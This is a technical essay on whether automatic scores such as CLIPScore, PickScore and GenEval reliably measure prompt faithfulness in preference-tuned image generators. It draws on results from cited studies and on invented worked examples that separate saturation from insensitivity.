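| Diffusion-DPO | 23.18 | 39.27 |
| DSPO | 23.29 | 39.38 |
| Kang and colleagues' variant | 23.38 | 39.19 |

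The variant has the highest PickScore and the lowest CLIP score, but the order of the three CLIP means could easily change with new pictures. Each mean has an error bar of 0.10, and the largest gap between two of them is 0.19. Kang and colleagues point out that CLIP's developers did not train it to predict human preferences, which would be a good explanation if the reversal is real. Li and colleagues wrongly describe CLIP as trained for that purpose.

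### A large change may not be a correct change

A standardised difference shows how much a score changed relative to its noise. Medical researchers disagree about whether it also shows how good the instrument is. COSMIN, a group that sets standards for health questionnaires, developed a checklist with more than 40 international experts. The checklist's manual calls such statistics "inappropriate" as measures of responsiveness, on the grounds that they measure the size of a treatment's effect rather than the quality of the instrument.

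Angst (2011), in *The new COSMIN guidelines confront traditional concepts of responsiveness*, defends them. He argues that if the same patients fill in two questionnaires before and after the same treatment, and one questionnaire shows a larger change, the difference must come from the questionnaires rather than the treatment. The same argument applies to images, since CLIP and PickScore rated the same pictures.

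In a reply published with Angst's article, four members of the COSMIN group accept that such a comparison can be informative but deny that a larger change always indicates a better instrument. They imagine a treatment with a moderate effect and three instruments that show effects of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.15. The second instrument is the best, because the first overstates the effect and the third understates it. By the same reasoning, PickScore's 0.60 for Diffusion-DPO doesn't by itself make it a better measure than CLIP, which shows 0.27. If tuning improved faithfulness slightly and appearance a lot, a good measure of faithfulness should show the smaller change.

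The COSMIN group's remedy is to compare changes in the instrument with changes in an outside criterion. Angst objects that the criterion cancels out. If a and b are the changes in two instruments and c is the change in the criterion, then

(a − c) − (b − c) = a − b

This is correct for average changes, but Angst also applies it to correlations, where it fails. The remedy measures how closely a and b each follow c from case to case. An invented test with four prompts shows the difference. The second column gives the change in the number of faithfulness checks the picture passes, and the others give the changes in two scores.

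| Prompt | Checks passed | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | +3 | −2 |
| 2 | +1 | +2 | +1 |
| 3 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
| 4 | −1 | −2 | +3 |

Both scores have an average gain of 1 point, a win rate of three prompts out of four, and a standardised difference of 0.46. But the change in Score A has a correlation of 0.96 with the change in checks passed, while for Score B the correlation is −0.96. Score B rises where the pictures became less faithful, which win rates and averages can't show.

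Angst's practical objections are stronger. Many things that doctors measure, such as pain, have no outside standard. Researchers also choose which predictions to test, how many to test, and how large a correlation counts as success, so a finding of "poor responsiveness" can depend on arbitrary choices. The COSMIN group concedes that no fixed number of predictions makes an instrument responsive, and it accepts standardised differences as evidence if researchers predict their size beforehand.

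Faithfulness is easier to check than pain, since anyone can look at a picture and see whether both cubes are red. The remedy is therefore more practical for image generators than for many health questionnaires.

On GenEval, Diffusion-DPO gave SDXL a net gain of about six correct images per hundred. At that rate, each correction would have to add about 20 points to the CLIP score, more than half of SDXL's score, to raise the mean by 1.17 points. The Pick-a-Pic prompts may have left more errors to correct than GenEval's did, but part of the rise probably has other causes, such as a closer match with style words or larger subjects in the frame. The CLIP score responded to the tuning, but its rise is too large to treat as a count of corrected errors.

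A collapsed model should score lower than the model it was tuned from. Kang and colleagues produced such a collapse when they increased the learning rate fivefold while tuning SD1.5. Against the untuned model, the collapsed one won 20.3 per cent of comparisons by PickScore and 32.3 per cent by CLIP, which convert to shifts of −0.83 and −0.46. The CLIP score moved in the right direction, but nearly a third of the collapsed model's pictures still scored higher than the originals.

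### Finding an outside criterion

Beaton, Bombardier and colleagues (2001) sorted studies of responsiveness by the kind of change they examine, and two of their categories apply here. In the first, researchers measure change where they expect improvement but nobody has confirmed it, such as the change in patients' scores after an operation that usually works. In the second, someone has judged which patients improved, and researchers analyse those patients' scores. Comparing a model's scores before and after tuning belongs to the first category. Moving to the second requires a judge, and Beaton and colleagues warn that patients, clinicians and those who pay for treatment may judge differently. The person who wrote a prompt and a hired annotator might also disagree about whether the images improved.

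PickScore is an appealing substitute for a human judge because it takes little compute and predicts human choices. Across Kang and colleagues' four tuned versions of SDXL, the mean gains in CLIP score and PickScore on Pick-a-Pic prompts have a correlation of 0.97. Most of that correlation comes from the MaPO version, whose scores barely changed, and four models are too few to support a strong conclusion.

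PickScore also isn't neutral, because it and the tuned models were both trained on data from Pick-a-Pic. If Pick-a-Pic users tend to choose warm light, both the tuned generator and PickScore will learn to favour it, and PickScore will rise whether or not other people share the taste. Li and colleagues also used PickScore to compare settings for DMPO, which gives DMPO a further advantage on that score. PickScore's larger response may therefore partly measure how well a generator absorbed its training data.

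Another result from Kang and colleagues suggests caution about treating high scores as evidence that a model has learned which images people prefer. They tested each tuned model on 5,000 image pairs they had not used for training, counting how often it met Diffusion-DPO's training target of improving noise prediction more for the chosen image than for the rejected one. The released Diffusion-DPO model met the target on 48 per cent of the pairs, slightly below chance, and Kang and colleagues' variant met it on 60 per cent.

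Li and colleagues collected human judgments, which are a better criterion. They generated pictures for 100 prompts with SD1.5, its DMPO version and four other tuned versions, then paired DMPO's pictures with those from each of the other models. For each of the 500 pairs, two or three annotators chose the picture they preferred, the one that was more appealing regardless of the prompt, and the one that matched the text better. DMPO did best on all three questions. It also had the highest mean CLIP score of the six models on every set of test prompts, and it beat SD1.5 by CLIP score in 65.6 per cent of comparisons on Pick-a-Pic prompts.

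Here the model with the higher average similarity score is also the one the annotators judged more faithful overall. But Li and colleagues pooled the annotators' answers across pairs, so the CLIP score could have risen mostly on pairs where the annotators saw no better match, as Score B did in the invented test.

An evaluator can run the stronger test on a few hundred prompts, generating an image for each prompt before and after tuning with the same seed. Annotators who haven't seen the scores then judge whether the tuned model's image matches the prompt better, equally well or worse. The evaluator calculates the mean change in CLIP score for each of these three groups. A responsive score should rise in the "better" group, stay about the same in the "equally well" group and fall in the "worse" group. The written forecast should include the expected size of these changes, or of their correlation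 with the annotators' answers.

Jiang and colleagues' method makes it possible to vary the strength of the tuning as well. At each step of generation, it combines the predictions of the untuned and tuned models:

prediction = untuned + w × (tuned − untuned)

Setting w to 0 gives the untuned model, setting it to 1 gives the tuned one, and values in between apply the tuning more weakly. They propose this to improve generation, but it could also test the score. If annotators find that faithfulness increases steadily as w goes from 0 to 0.5 to 1, a responsive score should increase too, but if they find that only appearance changes, the score should stay flat.

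## Telling saturation from insensitivity

Suppose annotators agree that a tuned model follows its prompts better, but its similarity score hasn't risen. The score may be insensitive to the errors that tuning corrected, in which case it wouldn't have risen for the same improvement in any model. Or it may be saturated, meaning that it rose with such improvements in weaker models but no longer does now that the images are better. Harder prompts or a newer scoring model can sometimes fix saturation, but harder prompts won't help if the score is insensitive to the error, such as placing cubes under a table instead of on it.

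Scores can level off among good images for four reasons. Many images may already have the highest score the scale allows, which is a true ceiling. The score may rise less as images improve, so that correcting an error adds 2 points to a poor image's score and almost nothing to a good one's. The prompts may be too easy. If the untuned model already gets 97 images in 100 right, tuning can correct at most three. The evaluator may also be outdated, because the model that produces the score was trained on older images and scores newer ones inaccurately.

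### Why a cosine has no visible ceiling

Researchers look for a ceiling in a health questionnaire by counting the patients with the top score, who can't show any improvement. The same count works for TIFA, where an image that passes every check scores 100. It doesn't work for CLIPScore, because matching images and captions rarely have a cosine similarity much above 0.4, and the maximum is 1. The count is therefore zero whether or not the score can still rise.

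Ba and colleagues deliberately built a ceiling into the labels they used to train a new scoring model. They divided the CLIP similarity by a threshold θ and capped the result:

label = min(CLIP similarity / θ, 1)

Every image above the threshold gets a 1, and a count would reveal the pile-up at once. Ordinary CLIPScore has no such cap.

A better test for saturation in a cosine score is whether another change to the same model raises the score on the same prompts. On Pick-a-Pic prompts, Diffusion-DPO raised SDXL's CLIP score by 1.17 points, while MaPO raised it by only 0.08, so a ceiling can't explain the flat score under MaPO.

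### Generated images that outscore photographs

People wrote the COCO captions to describe particular photographs, so those photographs should match their captions about as well as any image could. Ross and colleagues scored both these photographs and images that four generators made from the same captions. CLIPScore is on a scale of 100 times the cosine similarity.

| Source of the images | CLIPScore, COCO | TIFA, COCO | CLIPScore, Winoground | TIFA, Winoground |
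|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 30.6 | 83.0 | 21.5 | 66.8 |
| Diffusion model using CLIP embeddings | 31.7 | 85.3 | 25.0 | 71.0 |
| Latent diffusion model, version 1 | 31.2 | 79.2 | 24.4 | 66.3 |
| Latent diffusion model, version 2 | 31.0 | 79.1 | 23.5 | 62.7 |
| GLIDE | 28.9 | 64.7 | 21.5 | 51.1 |

On COCO, three of the four generators get higher CLIPScores than the photographs. Only one scores higher than the photographs on TIFA and the other two question-based metrics that Ross and colleagues tested. That generator may have matched the captions better than the photographs did. The two latent diffusion models' higher CLIPScores probably reflect something other than faithfulness to the captions.

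The score kept rising past the level of the photographs, so it had not hit a ceiling there. But if a generator can score higher than a photograph without being more faithful, an evaluator can't assume that a tuned model's gain in that range means it has become more faithful.

Ross and colleagues suggest that real photographs may be busier scenes with more to process. That fits how cosine similarity works, because anything the caption leaves out pulls the image's embedding away from the caption's. There are at least two other possible explanations. One is that the top scorer itself uses CLIP embeddings, which may raise its CLIP score without making its images better. *GLIDE* (2021), which introduced the weakest generator in the table, reports that steering generation with CLIP raised the CLIP score much more than a rival method did, but people found that the rival's images looked better and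 matched their prompts more closely. A second explanation is that the scoring model may favour generated images in general. *Invisible Relevance Bias* (2023) reports that text-image search models tend to rank AI-generated images above real ones even when the generated images are no more relevant to the query. The bias appeared in models with different architectures and training data.

The Winoground results point to insensitivity. Winoground pairs captions that use the same words in a different order, which is hard for a score that ignores word order. CLIPScore gives GLIDE's images and the photographs the same score, 21.5, while TIFA scores GLIDE almost 16 points below the photographs. Saturation can't have caused the tie, since another generator reached a CLIPScore of 25.0 on the same captions.

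On COCO, CLIPScore may separate the generators about as well as TIFA does, although it ranges only from 28.9 to 31.7 and TIFA ranges from 64.7 to 85.3. A narrow range suggests saturation only if it is small relative to the spread of scores across images. If the standard deviation of CLIPScore across images is 4 points, roughly what Koroglu and colleagues found with a ViT-L/14 checkpoint, its range is 0.7 standard deviations. TIFA's range would be 0.8 standard deviations if its standard deviation were 25 points, which is an assumed figure. With 11,525 images per generator, the standard error of a mean CLIPScore would be only about 0.04 points, so even the 0.2-point gap between the two latent diffusion models would be well above the noise.

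### A weaker response to better images

Ba and colleagues provide some evidence that CLIP's response flattens. Each stronger pair in this table comes from their test of enriched prompts and contains a richer image and one that Pick-a-Pic users preferred. Each weaker pair contains the preferred image and the one those users rejected. The percentages show how often each score was higher for the image labelled as better.

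| Score | Weaker pairs | Stronger pairs |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 64.3% | 52.8% |
| ImageReward | 64.6% | 58.0% |
| HPSv2 | 67.0% | 71.6% |
| PickScore | 74.8% | 75.4% |
| Aesthetic score | 50.9% | 77.8% |

CLIP drops almost to chance in the stronger pairs and PickScore doesn't, so the stronger pairs are not simply harder for every score. Ba and colleagues take this as a flaw in CLIP, but the labels in the stronger pairs don't come from human choices, and the aesthetic score's jump from 51 to 78 per cent suggests that the two images in a stronger pair differ mostly in looks. If both images follow the prompt equally well, a good measure of faithfulness should also be close to 50 per cent. The drop shows that CLIP stops tracking quality among better images, but showing that it stops tracking faithfulness would require faithfulness ratings for both images in each pair. CLIP's starting figure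 is also uncertain, because Pham and colleagues found that it agreed with Pick-a-Pic choices only 50 per cent of the time.

### A flat score while quality falls

If a score is saturated, meaning it can't rise because the images are already very good, making the images much worse should still lower it. If the score stays flat, saturation isn't the problem.

*Exposing Blindspots* (2025) describes such a case. It tested five image-editing models on pictures covering six countries. Each model had to change a picture to represent, for example, traditional clothing in Korea, and then repeat the edit on its own output, for five edits in total. Seventeen experts rated pictures of their own country from 1 to 5 for image quality and for cultural representation, and the average of the two ratings was the human score.

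After five edits, CLIPScore rose by 0.7 per cent on average, while the human score fell by 44.2 per cent. (Averaging the separate results for each model and country gives a fall of about 41 per cent.) The contrast was sharpest for Qwen-Image-Edit on pictures of Nigeria, where CLIPScore rose by 5.1 per cent and the human score fell by 66.1 per cent. For four of the five models, most final ratings were below 2.5, so the images were no longer good enough for saturation to explain why CLIPScore missed the decline. The exception was Stable Diffusion 3.5, whose human score fell by only about 3 per cent.

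The editors often signalled a country with superficial cues such as flags and changes of palette. This may explain the rising scores, because a flag easily matches a country's name even if the clothing is wrong. But the human score doesn't measure prompt faithfulness. A picture can become ugly and culturally inaccurate and still show clothing in Korea, so a score that measured only the match with that short prompt could correctly stay flat. The aesthetic score, which ignores the prompt, fell clearly over the five edits, so part of the decline in the human score was due to a loss of visual quality.

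The size of the rise is also doubtful. One appendix gives final CLIPScores of about 1.9 to 2.1, and another gives averages that rise from 3.0 to 3.2, an increase of nearly 7 per cent. Neither fits the usual definition, since even a CLIPScore of 1.9 would require a cosine of 0.76. It is safer to conclude that CLIPScore did not detect a decline that the experts saw easily.

### GenEval and newer images

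GenEval marks each image as a pass or a fail. A detector trained on COCO photographs looks for the objects in the prompt, a CLIP model classifies their colours, and a geometric rule compares their positions. When GenEval came out in 2023, its results matched human judgment on 83 per cent of images.

Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEval 2*, tested whether those verdicts still hold for newer generators. Three annotators judged every image, with separate questions for the match with the prompt and for image quality so that looks would interfere less with the first answer. These are the percentages of correct images, ordered by the human result:

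| Generator | GenEval | Human judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 |
| SDXL | 53.5 | 56.6 |
| Flux.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 69.8 | 75.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 |

GenEval's scores were within about 3 points of the annotators' scores for the two oldest generators, but 17.7 points too low for Gemini. Kamath and colleagues call this benchmark drift and point out that papers often report gains of only 2 or 3 points. In one of their examples, Bagel drew a toothbrush in the right place, but GenEval's detector labelled it a bird, probably because toothbrushes in COCO photographs are usually in bathrooms or hands. The position rule also fails some correct images. For example, a suitcase under a table overlaps the table in the picture,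 and GenEval counts too much overlap as an error.

The prompts had become too easy as well. Many newer systems use a language model to expand the prompt before generating the image. With expanded prompts, the annotators scored Flux.1-dev, Bagel, Qwen-Image and Gemini between 94.8 and 96.7 per cent, while GenEval scored them between 79.6 and 87.2. Gemini ranked first of the four with the annotators but third on GenEval. Its GenEval score of 82.1 suggests that it had 18 points left to gain, but by the annotators' scores it had only about 3.

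*EPIC* (Mun, Cho and Ok, 2026) found the same kind of error with a different audit. Its method checks a generated image against each requirement of the prompt, then edits or regenerates the image if any requirement is unmet. GenEval failed 227 of the resulting images, but GPT-5.5 judged 190 of those to be correct, including all 16 failures on prompts with two objects and 32 of the 36 on positions. The category results imply about 2,200 images in total, so accepting GPT-5.5's judgments would raise the share of correct images from about 90 to 98 per cent. That is an upper estimate, because the audit didn't look for errors among the images that had passed, and GPT-5.5 may be too lenient. *UniEvo-VL* (2026) accordingly warns against reading a GenEval score below 0.95 as a matching shortfall in correctness.

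These results matter less for preference tuning, because most published comparisons start from SD1.5 or SDXL. According to the annotators, SDXL got more than 40 per cent of GenEval's prompts wrong, so it had plenty of room to improve, and GenEval judged its images fairly accurately. Diffusion-DPO's rise from 53.4 to 59.6 is therefore still reasonable evidence of better faithfulness. GenEval is more likely to misjudge images if tuning also changes their style, because detectors often misjudge artistic styles that are rare in their training data (Marjit, Baiju and colleagues, 2026, *DynEval*).

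Similarity scores can have the same problem. *Learning to Generate Semantic Layouts for Higher Text-Image Correspondence in Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2023) reports that CLIP scores rose and fell inconsistently on urban street scenes as the guidance scale increased, and attributes this to how much those scenes differ from ordinary photographs. GenEval's drift doesn't establish whether images from newer generators make CLIPScore unreliable in this way.

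### What GenEval 2 changed

Kamath and colleagues replaced both the prompts and the evaluator. GenEval 2 has 800 prompts that combine 40 objects, half of which are outside COCO's categories, with attributes, relations and counts from two to seven. Each prompt contains 3 to 10 "atoms", the separate details an image must match. "Two red cubes on a blue table" would have six: two, red, cubes, on, blue and table.

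Annotators found that the best system, Qwen-Image with expanded prompts, got 85.3 per cent of the atoms right but only 35.8 per cent of whole prompts. Prompts with more atoms were much harder. Without expanded prompts, for example, Gemini got 58 per cent of three-atom prompts right and 4 per cent of ten-atom prompts.

The new evaluator, Soft-TIFA, asks a vision-language model one question per atom and records the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. The arithmetic mean of these probabilities estimates the share of atoms the image depicts correctly. The geometric mean, which multiplies n probabilities and takes the nth root, penalises a single error more and is meant to indicate whether the image matches the whole prompt. If five atoms of the cube prompt have a probability of 0.9 and the sixth has 0.1, the arithmetic mean is 0.77 and the geometric mean is 0.62.

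Kamath and colleagues compared evaluators by the probability that a correct image scores higher than an incorrect one. With the same vision-language model, this was 94.5 per cent for the geometric version of Soft-TIFA, 92.4 for VQAScore and 91.6 for TIFA. They repeated the test with three vision-language models of different ages. VQAScore agreed well with people on generators older than the vision-language model and less well on newer ones. Soft-TIFA's agreement declined less, although they expect that it could drift too. It already scores verbs such as "chasing" too low, giving newer generators an average of 31.4 where people gave 65.0.

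Harder prompts can change which system looks better. Mun and colleagues compared EPIC with a method that generates 32 images and keeps the one a vision-language model rates highest. On the original GenEval, the 32-image method led by 96.4 to 90.0. On GenEval 2, EPIC led by 71.5 to 41.6. But volunteers' comparisons of the two methods' images on another set of 200 prompts showed no significant difference in how well the images matched the prompts. GenEval 2 may favour EPIC because both check separate requirements in much the same way.

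Prompts can also be too hard. SDXL got no prompt with six or more atoms completely right, so an improvement from two correct atoms to four wouldn't change its share of fully correct prompts. Its atom-level score of 45.3 per cent has room to rise or fall, which makes that the better measure for testing a tuned SDXL.

### Fitting separate slopes for weak and strong images

An evaluator can tell saturation from insensitivity by plotting similarity scores against human ratings of faithfulness. *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience* (2025) has a similar plot for real scenes and speech rather than generated images. It shows how accurately people matched images with one of four utterances at different CLIP scores. People were near chance when the score was low, and their accuracy rose with the score, though less steeply than CLIP's own accuracy on the same task.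 A test for saturation needs the human rating on the horizontal axis instead, to show how much the score rises as faithfulness improves.

The evaluator generates several images per prompt with weak and strong models, including the model before and after tuning. Raters who haven't seen the scores record the share of the prompt's requirements that each image meets. To remove differences between prompts, the evaluator subtracts each prompt's average from both the scores and the ratings, then fits

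adjusted score = a + b × adjusted rating

once for the weaker images and once for the stronger ones. The slope b is the rise in the score as the rating goes from 0 to 1. Suppose that, on prompts with four requirements, b is 8 among weak images and 1.2 among strong ones. Meeting one more requirement then adds 2 points to a weak image's score and 0.3 to a strong one's. If tuning does this for a net six images per hundred, the mean should rise by 0.12 in the first case and 0.018 in the second.

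Next, the evaluator repeats the fit on harder prompts. These should lead to more errors of the same kind, for example by naming more coloured objects. If the harder prompts add positions and counts instead, the slope may flatten only because CLIP has trouble with those.

| Weak images | Strong images, ordinary prompts | Strong images, harder prompts | Likely cause of a flat score |
|---|---|---|---|
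| Score rises with rating | Nearly flat | Nearly flat | Response flattens among good images |
| Score rises with rating | Almost no errors, so no reliable slope | Score rises with rating | Ordinary prompts are too easy |
| Score rises with rating | Score rises, but newer images score lower at the same rating | Same pattern | Evaluator is outdated |
| Nearly flat | Nearly flat | Nearly flat | Score is insensitive to these errors |
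| Score rises with rating | Score rises with rating | Score rises with rating | Faithfulness hardly improved, or noise hid the change |

Noise in the ratings can imitate saturation. Random rating errors shrink a fitted slope to

fitted slope = true slope × reliability of the ratings

and reliability is usually lower among strong images because their true faithfulness varies less. If the error variance is 0.25 and the true variance is 1 among weak images and 0.25 among strong ones, the reliabilities are 0.8 and 0.5. A true slope of 8 in both groups would then appear as 6.4 and 4. More raters per image reduce the problem. The evaluator should also use one set of raters to sort the images into weak and strong and another set to fit the slopes, or chance errors in the ratings will influence which group an image joins.

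The human results for GenEval allow a rough version of the test, with generators in place of images. GenEval's score rises by 0.70 points for each point of human score among the four generators that people rated lowest, and by 0.55 among the four they rated highest. This apparent flattening comes from one generator, Gemini, without which the second slope is 0.78. A more informative comparison is between Flux.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, which people rated only 2 points apart but GenEval scored 7 points apart. A score that only flattened would be about the same for equally faithful generators, so the gap suggests that GenEval scores some generators' images less accurately than others'.

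## Checking the score against human judgments

A score can match human judgment in four ways, though papers often summarize the match in a single correlation. It can rank individual images from worst to best, regardless of prompt. It can identify the better of two images for the same prompt. It can rank generators correctly by their average scores. Or it can track how a generator changes after tuning, rising on prompts where people see an improvement and falling where they see a decline. Evaluating preference tuning requires this last kind of agreement, which researchers test least often.

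### Four correlations from the same ratings

*Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026), a study of generated text, has formulas for two of these, and they work equally well for images. Suppose that several models each make an image for n prompts, that x stands for the scores and y for the human ratings, and that C is a correlation. Then

agreement within a prompt = (1/n) Σᵢ C(xᵢ, yᵢ)

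agreement on models = C(x̄, ȳ)

where xᵢ lists the scores of all the models' images for prompt i, and x̄ lists each model's average score. For single images, the evaluator puts every image in one long list and correlates x with y. For tuning, the evaluator correlates the changes, prompt by prompt:

agreement on change = C(x after − x before, y after − y before)

These can differ widely, as in this invented test with four prompts and three generators. Each cell gives the human rating out of 10, followed by the score.

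| Prompt | Old generator | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 / 18 | 1 / 20 | 2 / 19 |
| 2 | 2 / 22 | 4 / 25 | 5 / 24 |
| 3 | 5 / 26 | 7 / 30 | 8 / 29 |
| 4 | 7 / 28 | 9 / 31 | 8 / 35 |
| Mean | 3.5 / 23.5 | 5.25 / 26.5 | 5.75 / 26.75 |

Over all twelve images, the score has a correlation of 0.94 with the ratings, and it ranks the three generators correctly. Within prompts, the higher-rated image also has the higher score in 8 of 12 pairs. The other four pairs are the four comparisons between the base model and the tuned one. The score fell on the three prompts where tuning helped and rose on the one where it hurt, so the correlation between the changes in score and the changes in rating is −1.

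A score can also correlate poorly with human ratings and still measure changes correctly. Suppose a score equals the human rating plus a fixed bonus for each prompt: 9 points for prompt 1, 5 for prompt 2, 2 for prompt 3 and nothing for prompt 4. Its correlation with the ratings over the twelve images is −0.19, but the bonuses cancel when the evaluator subtracts one score from another for the same prompt, so the change in score equals the change in rating. A poor correlation over single images is therefore not enough to rule out CLIPScore as a before-and-after measure.

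### Ordering single images

Most published correlations are of the single-image kind, and CLIPScore's are low. Ramos, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *DEPICT*, compared scores on three collections of rated images. GenAI-Bench has 9,600 images for 1,600 prompts from professional designers, and TIFA160 has 800 images for 160 prompts. In both, people rated the match with the prompt from 1 to 5. The test split of RichHF-18K has 955 images, each with a human misalignment score. These are the rank correlations, where DEPICT is the researchers' own question-based score and the brackets give the vision-language model that answers the questions:

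| Score | GenAI-Bench | TIFA160 | RichHF-18K |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 0.168 | 0.300 | 0.057 |
| PickScore | 0.354 | 0.428 | 0.392 |
| ImageReward | 0.340 | 0.621 | 0.275 |
| VQAScore (original model) | 0.553 | 0.695 | 0.483 |
| VQAScore (Qwen3-VL-4B) | 0.628 | 0.658 | 0.607 |
| DEPICT (Qwen3.5-27B) | 0.720 | 0.780 | 0.667 |

Ramos and colleagues took the CLIPScore figures from earlier publications and ran VQAScore and DEPICT themselves. With thousands of images, chance can't explain the gap between 0.168 and 0.628.

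On RichHF-18K, CLIPScore's rank correlation with human judgments is almost zero, but its Pearson correlation is 0.302 under a protocol that first fits a curve to the scores. A small group of badly mismatched images with very low scores could produce both results. If so, CLIPScore would detect gross failures but be of little use for comparing the rest. That would be a serious weakness in a test of tuning, since few tuned models fail that badly.

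An average over many kinds of prompts can also hide large differences between them. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Kasaei, Aghayari et al., 2025) tested twelve metrics on 2,400 images from T2I-CompBench++, a benchmark that sorts its prompts into eight categories and includes human scores. No metric ranked first in every category, and CLIPScore did not rank first in any.

| Category | CLIPScore | Best metric |
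|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.282 | DA Score, 0.772 |
| Shape | 0.291 | ImageReward, 0.520 |
| Texture | 0.535 | ImageReward, 0.734 |
| Positions in the picture plane | 0.369 | VQAScore, 0.533 |
| Positions in depth | 0.315 | DSG, 0.427 |
| Other relations | 0.439 | HPS, 0.535 |
| Counts | 0.223 | TIFA, 0.526 |
| Complex prompts | 0.276 | VQAScore, 0.638 |

(DA Score is a question-based score that asks about each object and its attributes, and HPS is the first Human Preference Score.)

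CLIPScore did better here than TIFA, DSG and DA Score on positions in the picture plane, which is surprising because CLIP does little better than chance when two pictures differ only in where the objects are. The likely reason is that generators often leave out one of the objects. If a prompt asks for a cube on a sphere and the picture has no sphere, people give it a low rating for position, and CLIPScore is also low because the sphere is missing. A correlation in a category called "spatial" is therefore weak evidence that a score can detect positions.

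Some of the leads are also too small to matter. DSG's lead over HPS for positions in depth was only 0.011, while a correlation of 0.3 has a standard error of about 0.05 if the images divide evenly into 300 per category.

CLIPScore does even worse where people expect things that the prompt doesn't mention. *Align Beyond Prompts* (2025) tests whether images respect world knowledge, and CLIPScore's rank correlation with human judgments there was 0.112, the lowest of the metrics tested. In *CULTURALFRAMES*, Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) asked people in ten countries to rate images of their own culture, and CLIPScore again did consistently poorly. One prompt describes a couple exchanging vows at a Hindu wedding, and raters could mark an image down for lacking a priest or a sacred fire. Those complaints are reasonable, but they go beyond prompt faithfulness in the narrow sense, so these results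 shouldn't count too heavily against a similarity score.

### Choosing between two images for one prompt

Preference datasets allow a test that more closely resembles preference tuning, since each record holds two images for the same prompt. *HPSv3* (2025) reports how often various scores were higher for the image people chose, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

| Source of the choices | CLIP ViT-H/14 | Aesthetic score | PickScore | HPSv3 |
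|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward test set | 57.1% | 57.4% | 61.6% | 66.8% |
| Pick-a-Pic | 60.8% | 56.8% | 70.5% | 72.8% |
| HPDv2 | 65.1% | 76.8% | 79.8% | 85.4% |
| HPDv3 | 48.6% | 59.9% | 65.6% | 76.9% |

On HPDv3, the newest of the four sets, CLIP does no better than chance. The aesthetic score, which doesn't use the prompt, beats CLIP on three of the four. People must therefore be choosing many of these images for their looks, so even a perfect measure of faithfulness to the prompt could score badly. The table is good evidence that CLIP doesn't predict preference, but we can learn little from it about whether CLIP measures faithfulness.

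Pair accuracies also vary more than their decimal places imply. CLIP's accuracy on Pick-a-Pic is 60.8 per cent, between the 64.3 per cent reported by Ba and colleagues and the 50 per cent reported by Pham and colleagues. Different checkpoints and selections of pairs could explain the spread.

*GenAI-Bench* (2024) reports a "pairwise accuracy" of 50.8 per cent for CLIPScore and 64.1 per cent for VQAScore. This measure covers every pair of images, including images for different prompts, and requires the score to reproduce human ties. Guessing would usually get less than 50 per cent, so CLIPScore's 50.8 per cent doesn't mean that it performs at chance.

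The more informative experiment in *GenAI-Bench* tests how well each metric selects images. For each of 800 prompts, DALL-E 3 and SDXL made nine images, and three annotators rated how well each image matched the prompt. The researchers then took the image each metric scored highest among the nine and looked up its human rating.

| How the image was picked | DALL-E 3 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.03 | 3.30 |
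| Highest CLIPScore | 4.01 | 3.37 |
| Highest PickScore | 4.09 | 3.47 |
| Highest VQAScore | 4.25 | 3.56 |
| Highest human rating | 4.61 | 3.95 |

For SDXL, choosing images by human rating gains 0.65 points over choosing at random. Choosing by CLIPScore achieves 11 per cent of that gain, and choosing by VQAScore achieves 40 per cent. For DALL-E 3, CLIPScore achieves none of the corresponding gain and VQAScore achieves 38 per cent. CLIPScore does best on SDXL's simpler prompts, where it achieves a fifth of the possible gain. On prompts that involve counting, comparison or negation, it achieves 6 per cent.

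(The last row is somewhat too high, because the same ratings both pick the image and grade it. An image that three annotators happened to overrate is more likely to win. The true shares are therefore larger for every metric, by an unknown amount.)

Of these tests, this one is the closest to comparing images from before and after tuning. The images come from the same generator and prompt, and the annotators judged faithfulness rather than general appeal. But the images differ only by seed, and tuning may change images in other ways. Differences between prompts can't explain CLIPScore's weak result here, so it matters more than the low correlation over single images.

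### Ordering models

A score that is weak on single images can still rank generators well, because averaging over many images cancels much of its error. In *Beyond Visual Quality* (2026), a benchmark of how image generators handle a moving viewpoint, one of the main automatic measures had a correlation of only 0.348 with human judgments on individual items. Yet the benchmark's automatic ranking of six systems differed from the human ranking only in the last two places.

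CLIPScore doesn't reliably manage even this. Koo, Hernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Text-to-Image Synthesis with a Conditional Fréchet Distance*, compared its rankings with human preferences in three settings:

| Source of the human preferences | Models | Squared correlation for CLIP | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| PartiPrompts Arena | 4 | 0.12 | 3 of 6 |
| HPDv2 test set | 10 | 0.63 | 7 of 45 |
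| Public leaderboard | 9 | 0.00 | 17 of 36 |

The squared correlations can mislead because squaring removes the minus sign. CLIP's highest value is 0.63, on HPDv2, but the scores that Koo and colleagues list for each model give a correlation of −0.80, which means CLIP ranked the models in nearly the reverse of the human order. The 0.12 for CLIP on PartiPrompts looks like an error. The same calculation on those four models gives about 0.001 for CLIP, although it reproduces the paper's 0.83 for HPSv2.

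A comparison of four models could hardly have settled the question anyway. For a correlation near zero, the usual approximation gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.96 to 0.96 with four models, and still from about −0.7 to 0.6 with nine. An uninformative score would put four models in the right order one time in 24, on average.

With so few models, a single unusual one can greatly change the correlation. Otani, Togashi and colleagues published CLIPScores and human ratings of how well images matched their prompts for four early generators and a set of real photographs. The correlation is 0.57 across all five, but 0.89 without LAFITE, a generator whose training rewarded high CLIP similarity. LAFITE also had the highest CLIP score and the lowest human preference of the ten HPDv2 entries. On PartiPrompts, Karlo, which generates images from CLIP embeddings, had the highest CLIP score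 and the fewest votes. CLIPScore's poor record in comparing models may be partly due to generators that use CLIP in training or to produce images.

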